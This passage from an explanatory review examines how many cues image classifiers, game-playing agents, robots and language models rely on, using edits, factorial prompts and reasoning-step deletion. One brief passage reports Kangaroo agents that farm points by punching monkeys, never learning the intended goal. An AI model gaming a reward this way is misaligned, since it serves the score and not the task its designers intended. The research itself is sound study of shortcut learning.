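The edits did not remove equal amounts of shape and texture, which weakens the comparison between them. By the study's measurements, shuffling left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. The measured reliance on texture might have been higher if the filter had removed as much of it. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits reduce cues without eliminating them.

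Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. In a control test, the researchers drew the lines of an 8 by 8 grid over intact photographs. The ResNet-50 with basic training scored 54% on these, compared with 7% on shuffled photographs. The lines alone lowered accuracy considerably, but shuffling lowered it more.

When Geirhos and colleagues removed texture more thoroughly by repainting the ImageNet photographs, the share of images for which an ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five answers fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Repainting adds a misleading texture and also changes colours and edges, so this drop probably overstates the network's dependence on texture, while mild smoothing probably understates it. The test also used 1,000 classes instead of 16, which makes each decision easier to change.

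Burgert and colleagues then suppressed two of the three cues at a time. Networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and could barely classify with only colour. Together with the losses from removing each cue alone, this is fairly good evidence that the networks use more than one of these cues, although shape contributes the most.

The dominant cue also varied by class. For 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, disrupting local shape did more damage than smoothing texture. Classes such as zebras, spiders' webs and guacamole depended unusually little on local shape, while classes such as sunglasses and coffeepots depended unusually heavily on colour. ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images were harmed more by removing colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images were harmed more by removing texture. A test limited to a few classes would have missed some of the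 cues.

### A game-playing agent and its opponent's paddle

Video games suit these experiments because researchers can change an object and watch how the agent plays. In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The agent, a network trained by trial and error to score points, receives the screen image and chooses a move.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), describes an agent that chooses its moves with a decision tree, so people can see which cues it uses. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the computer opponent constantly follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996.

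Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing as before. Both the decision-tree agent and ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. A decision-tree agent trained without the opponent in its inputs played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the game does not require this cue.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* had already suggested the same dependence in 2021. Agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball seemed to find a better policy than those whose opponent followed it only part of the time, but they also seemed prone to generalize poorly. The study proposed that these agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to where the ball was.

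The word "additional" affects how many cues to count. The tree is direct evidence of a policy that mostly uses the paddles. For the ordinary networks, the test shows only that they need to see the opponent to play well. A network that averaged the positions of the ball and the opponent would also play well in training and fail when the opponent disappeared. To distinguish that network from one that uses only the opponent, a researcher could hide the ball and leave the opponent visible. Only the network that uses the opponent alone would keep playing well.

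*Does DQN really learn?* (2022) offers another explanation for failures in Pong: agents learn to exploit the weaknesses of one particular opponent and fail when it plays differently. That may explain some results, but not those of the test with the invisible opponent, whose play did not change. However, screens without a visible opponent did not occur in training, so unfamiliarity may have contributed.

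### Altered versions of other games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended these tests to 17 Atari games. They trained agents on the original games or used existing agents, then tested them on altered versions without further training. In the altered Pong, the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball approaches the agent.

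The table gives typical scores for agents trained with two algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 391 | 413 | 303 | 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
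| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 1,406 | 1,533 | 11,514 | 10,415 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

The PPO agent lost badly to the motionless opponent, while the IMPALA agent still won. In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a road, which should be easy when the cars have stopped, but the PPO agent lost most of its points. The cars' motion therefore affected its decisions even when the cars were no threat.

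Other edits did the PPO agent little or no harm. It scored slightly higher after the bricks in Breakout were recoloured, and after the shields in Space Invaders were moved by one pixel. The same one-pixel shift cut the score of an agent trained with a different algorithm, DQN, from 4,173 to 1,314. Agents trained on the same game can therefore depend on different details.

Blüml and colleagues also tested about 130 people on 15 of the games. People's scores rose on 13 of the altered versions, and most agents' scores fell sharply on the majority of them. Some of the human gain may come from practice, because everyone played the original game first.

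A score can fall for reasons other than the loss of a cue. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captured baby kangaroo but can also earn points by punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and their coconuts, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch, so the edit also removed their main source of points. The zero score shows that the agent had not learned to reach the baby, but not that it used the monkeys as a cue for where to go.

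Results from recolouring the paddle and ball in Breakout need similarly careful interpretation. The PPO agent receives small greyscale frames, so recolouring changes the objects' brightness, which the network may use to locate them. An agent that lost track of the ball would play badly whether its policy used few cues or many.

These failures can indicate that an agent depends on many cues, although researchers usually call them shortcuts, which suggests that it uses too few. In Freeway, the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to 25 when every car was black, to 21 when a random car stopped, and to 8 when all the cars stopped. If an agent does worse after each of several separate edits, its policy depends on all the edited cues. PARITY is the extreme case, since changing any cue reverses its decision. Fragile behaviour therefore shows a lack of redundancy, but to judge how many cues an agent uses,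 the analyst has to count the edits that affect its behaviour.

Recent software makes such counts more practical. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can directly change the rules, objects and graphics. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, and the agents mostly scored lower on the altered versions. Researchers can combine the edits freely, as a factorial experiment requires. An agent can complete 100 million training steps in under an hour on a single processor, so researchers can train several agents and check whether they use the same cues.

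### How cues drop out of an agent's policy

An agent's own habits can make some cues unnecessary. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls this policy confounding. In its example, an agent always has a key by the time it reaches location 6, so it can infer from its location that it has the key and stop checking. The shortcut fails if something takes the agent off its usual route and puts it at location 6 without the key. A test that only observes the agent's normal behaviour cannot show whether it checks for the key.

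Training examples can have the same effect on a robot. In an experiment from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was stacked on top. In the training examples, each motion usually appeared with a different background colour. With the background that usually went with horizontal pulls, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally and making the stacked book fall. After the researchers rebalanced the examples, it succeeded 84% of the time. The stacked book was visible throughout, so the robot had the right cue but often followed the background instead.

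### Why saliency maps are not enough

A saliency map colours the parts of the screen that an attribution method scores highly. For the Pong networks, the maps marked the ball and both paddles. They correctly showed that the opponent mattered, but not what the network used the opponent for, or that play would collapse without it. An observer could easily conclude from the maps that the agent tracked the ball and used the opponent's position to aim shots past the opponent.

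*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain how agents play. Of the 46 claims it found, only three had additional or more direct experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested several such explanations by changing the state of the game. In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps gave the displayed score almost as much weight as the player's own character. They froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it from time to time, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance got worse to differing degrees, although the displayed score has no bearing on how to play well, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the edits, the correlation between the change in points earned and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

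The agent was sensitive to the displayed score, as the saliency maps suggested, but the maps could not show which changes to the score would hurt the agent's performance. In another test, enemies close to the player looked more salient to an observer, but measurements found no relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sum the saliency of the pixels in each object and track the totals during training. This gives a profile over a few named cues instead of thousands of pixels. They acknowledge that a profile cannot establish that the agent uses an object, so they also test the agent's behaviour, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout. Saliency is useful here for choosing which cues to edit.

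### Named cues in prompts

Prompts for language models are well suited to factorial experiments, because a researcher can set each fact independently. If a model decides on loan applications that contain nine yes-or-no facts, 512 prompts cover every combination, and no two facts are correlated. The researcher can then regress the model's decisions on the facts, as in policy capturing, but without the correlations that make it hard to estimate the weights from court archives. The order and wording of the facts can also affect the answer, so the researcher has to vary those too.

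The same designs apply when the cues are passages that accompany a question. If two of ten passages contain the answer, removing either one alone doesn't change the model's answer, so a test that removes one passage at a time may give a count of zero. The researcher can remove both together, or change the answer in one of them and see which version the model gives. The researcher must also ask the question without any passages, because the model may have learned the answer in training.

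*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined how a language model's policy comes to depend on an irrelevant cue. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to decide when to use a search tool, and varied how often a superficial marker in the prompt coincided with a particular type of task. When they coincided in 80 to 100% of the training examples, the marker later triggered searches on mathematics problems. At 70% and below, this effect largely disappeared. Adding a reward for searching only when necessary nearly eliminated the effect without lowering accuracy.

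The threshold in *Spurious Tool Use* resembles the switching points that Marty and colleagues found in image classifiers. The paper does not establish whether the threshold is similar for other cues and larger training runs. Its results also concern only one marker, so they show whether the models learned to use that cue but not how many others they used.

### Minimal sets of reasoning steps

Many language models write out their reasoning in steps before they answer. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, looked for the smallest set of steps that preserves a model's answer. They started with the full text and repeatedly deleted the step whose removal seemed to do the least harm, as long as the answer stayed the same. As with backward selection on pixels, this method may miss a smaller set that also preserves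 the answer.

Across six sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, an average of 46% of the steps could be removed. The number of steps fell from 9.8 to 3.8 for GPT-5 on school mathematics problems, but only from 10.2 to 6.7 for a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on problems from a difficult mathematics competition.

The shortened reasoning preserved the original answer in 86% of cases on average, and in 77% for the smaller model on the competition problems. Both figures should be 100%, because the procedure allows a deletion only if the answer stays the same. The check during the search may have differed from the final one, or the models may not answer consistently. Some of the reported sets were not sufficient in the final test, so their sizes may be too low.

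Chowdhury and Manocha also measured each step's necessity by deleting it alone and recording how much less likely the original answer became. The top three steps accounted for 65% of the total. This figure may overstate the concentration, because steps that repeat the same fact can each score close to zero, as redundant cues do when flipped one at a time. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge this limit, so they also test whole sets of steps.

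### Is a reasoning step a cue?

A written step is a cue in the sense that it becomes part of the text from which the model produces its answer, and changing it can change that answer. But the model derived the step from the prompt, so relative to the original question it is an intermediate result, more like an internal part of a network than a piece of the input.

The number of reasoning steps can be smaller or larger than the number of cues the answer depends on. Suppose the prompt lists nine lamps, all on, and asks whether at least five are on, which is the TALLY policy in words. A model might write "Nine lamps are on", then "Nine is more than five", and answer yes. Keeping only the first step would probably preserve the answer, so the minimal set would contain one step, although that step summarizes nine cues. If the question is whether lamp 1 is on, a model could describe all nine lamps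 in nine steps and still base its answer only on lamp 1.

Bogdan's study treats the number of reasoning steps as the number of cues a model combines. Seven models answered 45 questions with no written reasoning, with about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or with no limit, which produced 7,875 responses. On highly uncertain questions, such as open-ended dilemmas and forecasts of unique events, longer reasoning reduced accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). It did not reduce accuracy in this way on comparable questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two most advanced ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

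Bogdan assigned the length of the reasoning at random, so the experiment is good evidence that asking for more reasoning made the answers to these questions worse. It is much weaker evidence about cues, because Bogdan did not vary how many facts affected the answers.

A direct test would give models questions with a known number of relevant facts, change those facts one at a time and in combination, and count how many affect the answer at each length of reasoning. If more facts affected the answer as the reasoning got longer, the number of steps would be a reasonable proxy for the number of cues. If the count stayed the same while the reasoning grew from three steps to fifteen, the model would only be using the extra steps to process the same cues for longer.
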